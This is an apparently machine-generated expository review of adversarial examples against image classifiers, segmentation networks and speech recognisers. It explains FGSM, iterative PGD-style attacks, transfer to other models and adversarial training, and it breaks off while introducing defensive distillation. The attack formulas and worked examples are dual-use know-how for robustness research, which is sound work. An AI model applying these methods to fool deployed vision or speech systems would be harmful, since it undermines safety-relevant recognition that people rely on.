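# Adversarial Examples in Image Classification, Segmentation and Speech Recognition

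## What an adversarial example is for a classifier, a segmentation network and a transcriber

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In an example from the university lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a classifier labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after a layer of noise too faint for people to see is added. Researchers first found this problem in deep networks in 2013, in image classifiers. It also affects segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a scene, and transcribers, which turn speech into text.

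Definitions differ slightly in how they limit the change to the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, requires the altered input to resemble the original, for instance under some measure of distance, and places the attack after training, when the model is already in use. (Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, called poisoning.) *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the attacker keep to some stated constraint. This looser definition is useful for cases like malware detection, where *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that an attacker may rewrite as much of a program as they like provided it still does its damage. For pictures and recordings, the usual constraint is that the change be small. This assumes that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer, so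 a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

### From numbers to scores, and back to the input

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, x. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel, a brightness between 0 and 1, and a colour picture has three such numbers per pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers.

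The network is a chain of layers. In the version that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write down, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero, and then adds a further list of numbers (the biases). The last layer produces one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, z, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

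yᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier assigns the image the class with the highest probability.

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the right answer. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the small example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to lower the average loss. It uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another batch of images.

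The loss also depends on the input, so we can hold θ fixed and use the same calculation to find how fast the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel. For a single score w·x, the sum of each weight times its pixel, the rate for weight wᵢ is the pixel value xᵢ, and the rate for pixel xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. In a deep network, a computer gets both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, with one more step to reach the input. Mądry and colleagues describe training as a search over θ for a lower loss on given images, and an attack as a search over changes to one image for a higher loss with θ fixed.

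### One label, a map of labels, a string of characters

For an image classifier, a wrong output is a wrong label, and the usual measure is the error rate, which Mądry and Kolter describe in *Adversarial Robustness* as the fraction of mistakes during testing. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an adversarial example only if the model labelled the original correctly, while others count any change of label. The choice affects the figures because a classifier that is right on 80% of untouched images already gets the other 20% wrong without any change to them.

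Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, built segmentation networks from ordinary classifiers. They changed the final layers to produce a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single set, then enlarged the grid to the size of the image. Their loss is the sum of a classifier's loss over all the pixels, so the input gradient is also a sum over pixels. Each output location depends on a wide patch of the input, 404 pixels across in their base model. A change to one pixel can therefore alter the labels of many others, some far away.

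A label map can be wrong in any number of its pixels, which makes the measure less obvious. Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right class, flatters a network when one class fills most of the picture, and in the data that Shelhamer and colleagues used about three quarters of the labels were background. The standard measure is mean IoU, for intersection over union. For each class, take the pixels where prediction and truth agree and divide by all the pixels that carry the class in either; then average over the classes. If nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels of class i that the network labels j, tᵢ the true number of pixels of class i, and K the number of classes:

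mean IoU = (1/K) Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / (tᵢ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ)

*A Review on Deep Learning Techniques Applied to Semantic Segmentation* (2017) gives this ratio as true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false negatives and false positives.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 75 of background and 25 of dog. A network that labels everything background has a pixel accuracy of 75%. Its IoU is 0.75 for background and 0 for dog, so the mean is 0.375. Another network finds the whole dog but also labels 25 background pixels as dog. Its pixel accuracy is also 75%, but its IoU is 0.67 for background and 0.5 for dog, a mean of about 0.58. Mean IoU scores the second network higher while still penalizing it for the mislabeled pixels. For this reason, *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) prefers mean IoU to pixel accuracy.

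A speech recognition system takes a sound wave as input. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) represents a recording as a list of 16-bit whole numbers, 16,000 for each second. The system studied, Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, cuts the sound into 50 frames a second and converts each frame into its frequencies. A network then gives every frame a probability for each letter, for the space and for a "blank" that stands for no character. Five seconds of audio make 80,000 input numbers and 250 frames. With 28 symbols to choose from in each frame, there are more than 10³⁶¹ possible sequences, compared with ten labels for a CIFAR-10 image. A separate decoding step searches these sequences for a likely phrase. The training loss, called CTC loss, is the negative log of the correct phrase's probability, summed over all the ways of spreading the phrase across the frames. Like the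 other losses, it has a gradient with respect to the input, with one component for each audio sample.

The usual measure of errors in a transcript is word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted and inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn on the light" and the transcript reads "turn off the lights please", two substitutions and one insertion in four spoken words give a rate of 75%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. The rate does not reflect meaning. Carlini and Wagner give the example of "test sentence" transcribed as "test sentense", which has a word error rate of 50% and is of almost no use to an attacker. In their speech experiments, they therefore count a success only when the transcript matches the attacker's phrase exactly.

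### The size of a change

The perturbation, δ, is whatever the attacker adds: the altered input is x + δ. It has as many coordinates as x, and the sum has to remain a valid picture or recording, with pixels still between 0 and 1, say. Three distances are in common use for its size, all members of a family called Lp:

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one coordinate.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
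- The L0 distance is the number of coordinates that changed at all. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours is.)

For a picture of four grey pixels and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the L∞ distance is 0.04, the L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and the L0 distance is 2.

The three distances can differ widely on a real image. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01, an L2 distance of about 0.55 and an L0 distance of 3,072. Changing a single number by 0.5 gives L∞ and L2 distances of 0.5 and an L0 distance of 1. An L2 limit of 0.6 allows both changes, but an L∞ limit of 0.01 allows only the first. A claim about robustness therefore means little unless it states both the distance and the limit, which is the perturbation bound ε. Many papers give ε for images in steps of the 0–255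 brightness scale, so 8/255 allows each value to move by eight steps, or about 0.03. For sound, Carlini and Wagner measure the largest change to any sample in decibels relative to the recording.

These distances are poor proxies for what a person sees or hears. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives two examples. Rotating a picture slightly is barely visible but produces a large change in any Lp distance, because nearly every pixel changes, while deleting a few important edges can alter what people see even though the Lp distance is small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the general point that closeness in Lp may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Habit seems to explain a good part of the distances' popularity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of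 32 attack papers used them. All 27 had more than a hundred citations, and half of them used the distances because other papers did. The same study tested people's perception of altered images and argued against defining a "small change" by Lp distances or by any of the three alternatives it tried, one of which compares images inside a deep network.

Carlini and colleagues concede most of this but still defend the distances. They argue that Lp limits are precise enough to test against, and that a model that fails under small Lp changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, although a model that withstands them may still fail. The argument is convincing as long as the realistic attacker can also set individual pixel values. It is weaker for an attacker who can only put a sticker on a road sign or play a sound across a room, because that attacker cannot always produce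 the changes that an Lp attack finds.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, and a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chose beforehand. For a classifier, an untargeted attack is never harder, since the attacker can run a targeted attack on every wrong label and keep the one that needs the smallest change. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that the distinction disappears when there are only two classes. With a thousand classes, the choice of target matters a good deal, and Carlini and Wagner report results for their image attacks with a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. In segmentation the target is a whole map of labels, and in speech it is a phrase. The two kinds of attack differ most in usefulness in speech, because a slightly garbled transcript rarely helps an attacker,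 whereas making a face-recognition system name the wrong person may be all the attacker wants.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and observe its outputs, or work on a different model. NIST divides query-based attacks into score-based attacks, in which the attacker gets the model's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, in which the attacker gets only the final label. An attack with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights, is called grey-box.

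Testers assume that the attacker has white-box access, even though this may look unrealistic, because of a principle from cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about its design is public except a secret, such as a key, that the owner can easily replace. As Carlini and colleagues observe, a model that withstands attackers with full knowledge will also withstand those with less, but the reverse does not hold.

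Keeping a model secret also gives only limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), classifiers with different architectures, or trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. An attacker without access to the target's weights can therefore train a substitute model, use the substitute's weights to make an adversarial example, and send that example to the target.

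### Two ways to write the attacker's problem

One can fix how much change to allow and ask how much damage fits inside the limit:

maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer and ‖δ‖ is the chosen distance. For a targeted attack one puts the target in place of y and makes the loss as small as possible. Or one can fix the outcome and ask how little change will bring it about:

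minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t

C is the model's final output, and t is the output the attacker wants. In both cases, x + δ must remain a valid input. The same formulas apply to all three kinds of system, with the loss and the type of output changed to suit each one.

In the bounded form, researchers attack every test input within ε and report the model's robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs it still handles correctly. The minimum-distance form gives the size of the smallest change that causes an error on each input, and papers report the mean or median. If these distances were known exactly for a classifier, its robust accuracy at any ε would be the share of images whose distance is larger than ε.

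The bounded form maximises the loss, which only approximates the attacker's goal of misclassification. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the first is correct, the loss has risen to 1.08 but the predicted label is still right. The minimum-distance form requires C(x + δ) = t. This condition is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient, and attacks replace it with a smooth penalty.

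In practice, no one can solve either problem exactly for a large network. Averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand random inputs is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but not to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attack instead searches for failures deliberately. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within the distance it used, but after a failed one, the model may be robust or a better attack may still find an example.

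## 2013–2014: the discovery in image classifiers and the linear explanation

### Before deep networks

Security researchers had been fooling classifiers for almost a decade before anyone fooled a deep network. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the work back to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Those filters were linear. They added up a weight for each word in an email and compared the total with a threshold. A spammer could misspell words that weighed heavily towards spam, or add words typical of legitimate mail, and people could still read the message. Attackers started with the words of largest weight so that they needed few changes. Before 2010, defenders were already training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more of the text.

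In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which scores a file by how close it is to stored training examples. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suspected that the complex non-linear transformation protected the detector. Biggio and Roli object that the attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this one, so its failure is weak evidence that the detector would resist a better attack.

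The better attack uses the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017) takes a score g(x) that is positive for malicious inputs and minimises it within a set distance of the original input. The attack takes a small step against the gradient of g and, if the new point is too far from the original, moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats this until g stops falling. Projected gradient descent (PGD), later the standard attack on image classifiers, is essentially the same loop.

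They first tried the attack on handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey-scale images. They altered a 3 until a linear support vector machine trained to distinguish 3s from 7s classified it as a 7, although the altered image looked only faintly like one. The total change was limited to about 2.5% of the maximum possible for such an image.

In the PDF experiment, the classifiers counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, but only because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled the file towards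 known harmless files, the attack worked on the networks too. It worked almost as well when the attacker replaced the real classifier with a surrogate trained on 100 files that the real one had labelled.

### Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change

According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy's group discovered adversarial examples in deep networks while studying what a network had learned about objects. The group looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label, and expected the background or the object's shape to change substantially. Instead, the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In 2024 the paper was runner-up for the first test-of-time award of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (NYU Courant, *Runner up for test-of-time award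 at ICLR '24*).

Their attack takes the minimum-distance form of the attacker's problem, with a chosen target label t. As the smooth stand-in for the condition that the label be t, they used the loss for the target, and minimised a sum:

c·‖δ‖₂ + loss(θ, x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is large, the best δ is close to zero and the label does not change, while a small c lets the label change easily but may make δ larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c to find one where δ is just large enough to produce t.

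For each c, the attack runs the minimisation with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, and so picks better steps than plain gradient descent. The attack uses the "box-constrained" version, which keeps every pixel within its valid range. A deep network's loss has many local minima, so the δ the attack finds may not be the smallest possible. The attack is also slow, because each image needs a series of optimisations.

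The best-known pictures from the paper are photographs that AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, originally labelled correctly. After the attack altered them, AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches. The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested adversarial examples made for one network on others, some with different layers and some trained on a separate part of the MNIST data. These other networks generally misclassified more of the adversarial examples than images with random noise of similar size, though far fewer than the network under attack did. This was harder to explain than the attack itself. An optimiser will no doubt find faults peculiar to one network's training, but there is no obvious reason for a second network,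 trained on other images, to have the same faults.

In 2013, researchers proposed that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of the space of images. Under this explanation, random noise and ordinary test images almost never land in a pocket, so accuracy on a test set can be high. Yet the pockets are spread so finely that there is one close to almost any image, much as there is a rational number close to any real number. A function with pockets like these has to vary sharply over short distances, so researchers suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little regularisation (the measures that stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data).

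In the same year, one group credited non-linearity with protecting a malware detector, while people elsewhere blamed it for the failures of image classifiers. The vulnerability of softmax regression already counted against blaming non-linearity. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and computes its scores as weighted sums of the pixels, so those scores cannot form pockets.

### Many small changes that add up

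Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, proposed the opposite cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that the networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

Their argument begins with the precision of the input. An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier ought to ignore such differences as well. So suppose that the attacker may move every value by at most ε, where ε is about that small, and that the model computes a single linear score w·x. The score of the altered image is

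w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

and the attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible. Each input contributes its own term wᵢδᵢ, and no choice of one δᵢ limits the others. The best choice for each is therefore to move by the full ε in the direction of its weight: up if the weight is positive, down if it is negative. In symbols,

δ = ε·sign(w)

Every term is now ε|wᵢ|. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

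The effect on the score grows with n, while the limit ε stays the same. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers of photographs, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the change to each input adds an average of 0.00007 to the score, and together the changes add about 10.5. If the score is the logit of a two-class model, this can raise it from −5 to 5.5, which raises the probability from under 1% to over 99%.

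Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each input moves up or down by 0.007 at random and every weight has size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker can move it √n times as far, which is nearly 400 times for this image. Noise is spread over all directions, so hardly any of it lies along the weights. The linear explanation therefore accounts for why noise seldom finds an adversarial example without assuming that such examples lie in rare pockets.

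The same arithmetic applies to the spam filters with even weights. For a weight vector of a given Euclidean length, the sum of the absolute weights is largest when all the weights are equal in size. Even weights, though a good choice against a spammer who can change a few words, are therefore the worst choice against someone who can change every input slightly.

The claim that the effect grows with n rests on the assumption that the average weight stays the same size as inputs are added. If training makes the weights smaller on larger images, the effect grows more slowly. Later researchers challenged the linear account on this point, among others.

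Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. A unit that replaces negative values with zero is linear on either side of zero. A maxout unit, which they used in most of their experiments, computes several linear functions and outputs the largest. Designers even tune S-shaped sigmoid units to operate mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve. If these choices make a network behave linearly over a distance of ε, an attack designed for linear models should also work against it.

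### The fast gradient sign method

For a network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. Write g for the input gradient at the original image. For a small δ the loss is approximately

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so the attacker has to maximise g·δ while moving no input by more than ε. This is the same problem as before with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

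δ = ε·sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Suppose an image has four pixels, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1) and ε is 0.1. Then δ is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.08. The pixel with a gradient of 0.1 changes by as much as the one with 0.5 because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

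The attack computes the gradient once and takes one step, so it takes about as much computation as processing the image once in training. It doesn't search for the smallest change that works or check whether the step caused a misclassification.

In the paper's most famous example, GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying photographs, labelled a picture of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step of ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs alone a nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change applies to the 32-bit numbers that go into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image. If so, an attacker who could only upload an ordinary image file could not have delivered it.

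One panda is a demonstration, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave no error rate for photographs of that size. Their measurements come from the much smaller images of MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

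The two values of ε are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the whole range, and the change is plainly visible as grey speckle. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this is acceptable because MNIST images are essentially black and white, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 photographs were preprocessed, which left their pixel values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither figure shows how often FGSM succeeds with changes too small to see.

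The formula predicts some of the difference. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and a 224 × 224 colour image has about 190 times as many. With weights of the same average size, a linear model of MNIST would need an ε about 190 times larger for the same effect.

Logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, is the cleanest test because its loss always rises as a linear score moves toward the wrong class, so FGSM finds the worst change within ε exactly. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a model trained to separate 3s from 7s got 1.6% of the original digits wrong, and 99% of them after FGSM with ε = 0.25. In a linear model the direction of attack doesn't depend on the image, so a single pattern works against every 3, and its negative works against every 7. People can't see any connection between that pattern and the difference between the two digits.

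FGSM's success indicates that the deeper models are roughly linear along the direction of attack. If the loss curved sharply within a distance of ε, the gradient at the original image would be a poor guide to the loss at the end of the step, and a single step would often fail. Against the maxout networks, it failed only about one time in nine. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits for an image of a 4 as it moves along the FGSM direction. The logits change in visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels hold over wide stretches of the line. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The results are weaker evidence about the cause, since they don't show why training left the networks so sensitive in that direction.

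### Why another model makes the same mistake

Transfer is puzzling under the pocket theory but almost expected under the linear theory. To raise the loss, δ only has to point broadly in the same direction as the gradient (g·δ must be positive) and be long enough. An attack made for one network therefore has a fair chance of working on any other whose gradient points in a similar direction.

Different networks also often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier comes out much the same when trained on different parts of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. The networks would therefore have similar weights and make similar mistakes.

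They tested this with three MNIST classifiers: a deep maxout network, softmax regression and an RBF network. The RBF network is the least linear of the three because each of its units responds only to images close to one stored point, with an output that fades in every direction. They made adversarial examples for the maxout network and kept those it got wrong. Softmax regression gave these examples the same wrong label as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time.

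That comparison is skewed because the RBF network made fewer errors. So they looked only at images that both models in a pair got wrong. On those images, softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, while the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Softmax regression, the more linear model, matched the maxout network's mistakes more closely, as the theory predicts.

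But 54.3% is also high, since two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. The RBF network agreed with softmax regression at nearly the same rate, 53.6%, and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" takes this to mean that the RBF network has a strong linear component. The digits themselves may instead account for some of the agreement. A damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, and any competent model might make the same mistake. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because all three models learned from the same digits. The paper claims only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

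### Testing the other ideas

If adversarial examples come from the quirks of a single network, averaging over many networks should remove them. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained on MNIST from different random starting weights. FGSM against the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 91.1%. When the attack used the gradient of only one member, the ensemble's error rate was still 87.9%. The networks shared an architecture and a training set, so a more varied ensemble could do better, but random quirks of training are clearly not the main cause.

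Another idea was that a model would be harder to fool if it learned what digits look like instead of only how to tell them apart, because it might then notice that an altered image is not a real digit. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this with a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which misclassifies only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test images. FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate to 97.5%. The paper allows that some other form of generative training might still help.

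Only the RBF network behaved differently. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25 it still misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on untouched images. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. "Immune" is a generous word for a model that is wrong more than half the time, though a system that could refuse to answer could use the low confidence to decide when to do so.

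The models also differed on images of pure noise. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested MNIST models on 10,000 samples of random noise and counted an error if any digit got a probability above 0.5. The maxout network had an error rate of 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors, and softmax regression had an error rate of 59.8%. The RBF network made no errors. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, so a linear model can be very confident far from any training example, whereas an RBF unit's output there is close to zero.

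As a natural next step, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but found them hard to train. Every model that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its own training images. They took this as a sign of a basic conflict between making models easy to train and making them resistant to small changes. The failed attempts give that view some support, but they may also partly reflect the training methods of 2014.

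### Training on adversarial examples

Because FGSM is so cheap, one can run it all through training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data and seen some benefit, but with L-BFGS the cost was too high for many experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues put the attack into the loss itself:

α·loss(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

For each batch of images, the training program computes g with the current weights, builds the altered images, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on both versions, using the correct label y for each. The network therefore always trains on attacks against its current weights. They set α to 0.5 and didn't try other values because this first guess worked well enough.

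Linear models gain little from this because they cannot give a constant output around each training image and still give different outputs for different images. A network with a hidden layer can do both if it has enough units, but training won't necessarily find such a network, and ordinary training doesn't require the output to be constant around each image.

For logistic regression one can write out exactly what adversarial training does, and this shows how it differs from an older technique that it resembles. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let M = y(w·x + b), where b is a constant that training also adjusts. M is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−M)). The worst change within ε lowers M by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss on the attacked image is

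log(1 + exp(−(M − ε‖w‖₁)))

L1 weight decay, a common form of regularisation, also penalises ‖w‖₁, but adds the penalty outside the loss. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 when M is 1, but only from 0.00005 to 0.0003 when M is 10. Adversarial training therefore almost stops pushing the weights down once the model gets an image right by a wide margin. Weight decay with the same coefficient adds 2 in both cases.

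With more classes, weight decay is even harsher, because it penalises the weights of every class as if an attacker could exploit them all at once, although no single δ can usually do so. On MNIST, adversarial training of maxout networks worked well with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% training error even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit.

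"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gave ordinary accuracy at least as much attention as resistance to attack. Its experiments started with a maxout network that already used dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random units during training. Adversarial training lowered the network's error on unmodified MNIST test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network still made mistakes on adversarial versions of its training images, so the researchers enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. The larger network's error was 1.14% without adversarial training, which was worse than the small network's. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, with four ending at 0.77% and one at 0.83%.

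The 0.782% error rate was the best published for models that don't use the positions of the pixels, but an earlier method had reached 0.79%, and the two results are statistically indistinguishable according to the paper. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, going from 0.94% to 0.782% means about 16 fewer mistakes. This result alone doesn't justify expecting the same improvement elsewhere, since MNIST is an easy task and larger photographs may behave differently.

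Adversarial training had a much bigger effect on the attack, cutting the maxout network's error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its mistakes, so nobody could use its confidence to identify them.

Training on random noise was no substitute for adversarial training. A network trained on images in which every pixel had moved up or down by ε at random had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε had an error rate of 90.4%. Both rates were close to that of a network with no special training. Because of the cancellation described earlier, random noise has almost no effect on the score and sometimes even lowers the loss, so the network has nothing to learn from it.

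They also tried perturbing the hidden layers during training. Szegedy's group had got its best results that way with sigmoid units, whose output has an upper limit. In units without such a limit, training made the outputs very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. This reduced the training loss without making the network more robust, and they concluded that it is usually better to perturb the input.

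Something similar may have happened, to a lesser degree, with the input attack. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made for the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when FGSM used its own gradient. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who only has access to a different network. If he does worse, he isn't finding the most damaging changes, probably because training has made the loss curve around each image so that the gradient no longer points to them. The gap is small, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

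The 17.9% is the network's error under one single-step attack, FGSM, and its error under the worst possible change of 0.25 could be anywhere above that. FGSM finds the worst change exactly for a linear model and approximates it well for a nearly linear one. Adversarial training makes the network less linear near its training images, so the approximation starts to fail there. Testing the defence properly would have required an attack that recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps. Later defenders used such an attack, PGD, for both testing and training.

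## 2016–2017: Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack on image classifiers

### FGSM in small steps

FGSM takes a single step, using only the gradient at the original image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, and xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α·sign(gₙ))

Here gₙ is the input gradient at the current image xₙ. The clip function resets any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the 0–255 brightness scale, to the nearest allowed value. They set α to 1, so each value moves by one brightness level per step. A value that starts at 100 with ε = 8 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and it can reverse direction if its gradient changes sign. The attack, which is projected gradient descent with FGSM's sign step, took 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20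 steps for ε = 16.

They also made a targeted version for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are nearly alike, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. The targeted version therefore aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, and each step lowers the loss for that class.

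The same three researchers measured how much the extra steps matter in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They attacked Inception v3, a deep network that labelled about 78% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. It still labelled 29.5% correctly after one step of size 16 towards the least likely class, but only 0.7% after 20 steps of size 1. Adversarial training on single-step examples raised accuracy to 73.9% under the one-step attack, but only to 1.5% under the 20-step attack. The 17.9% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for adversarial training under FGSM may therefore have been far too optimistic.

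The finer perturbations are also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the photographs, using 102 random images for each setting. With ε = 16, the network's accuracy on FGSM images was 36% both before and after printing. On images from the least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 1% before printing to 60% after, while accuracy on photographs of the unaltered images was 71%. They also found that adversarial examples made in many steps transferred to other networks somewhat less often than those made in one.

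### Defensive distillation

Meanwhile, a defence based on distillation seemed to work extremely well. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to train a small network to imitate a large one. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) used it to train a network to imitate another of the same size, in the hope that the copy would be harder to fool.

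Their method depends on a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax:

yᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

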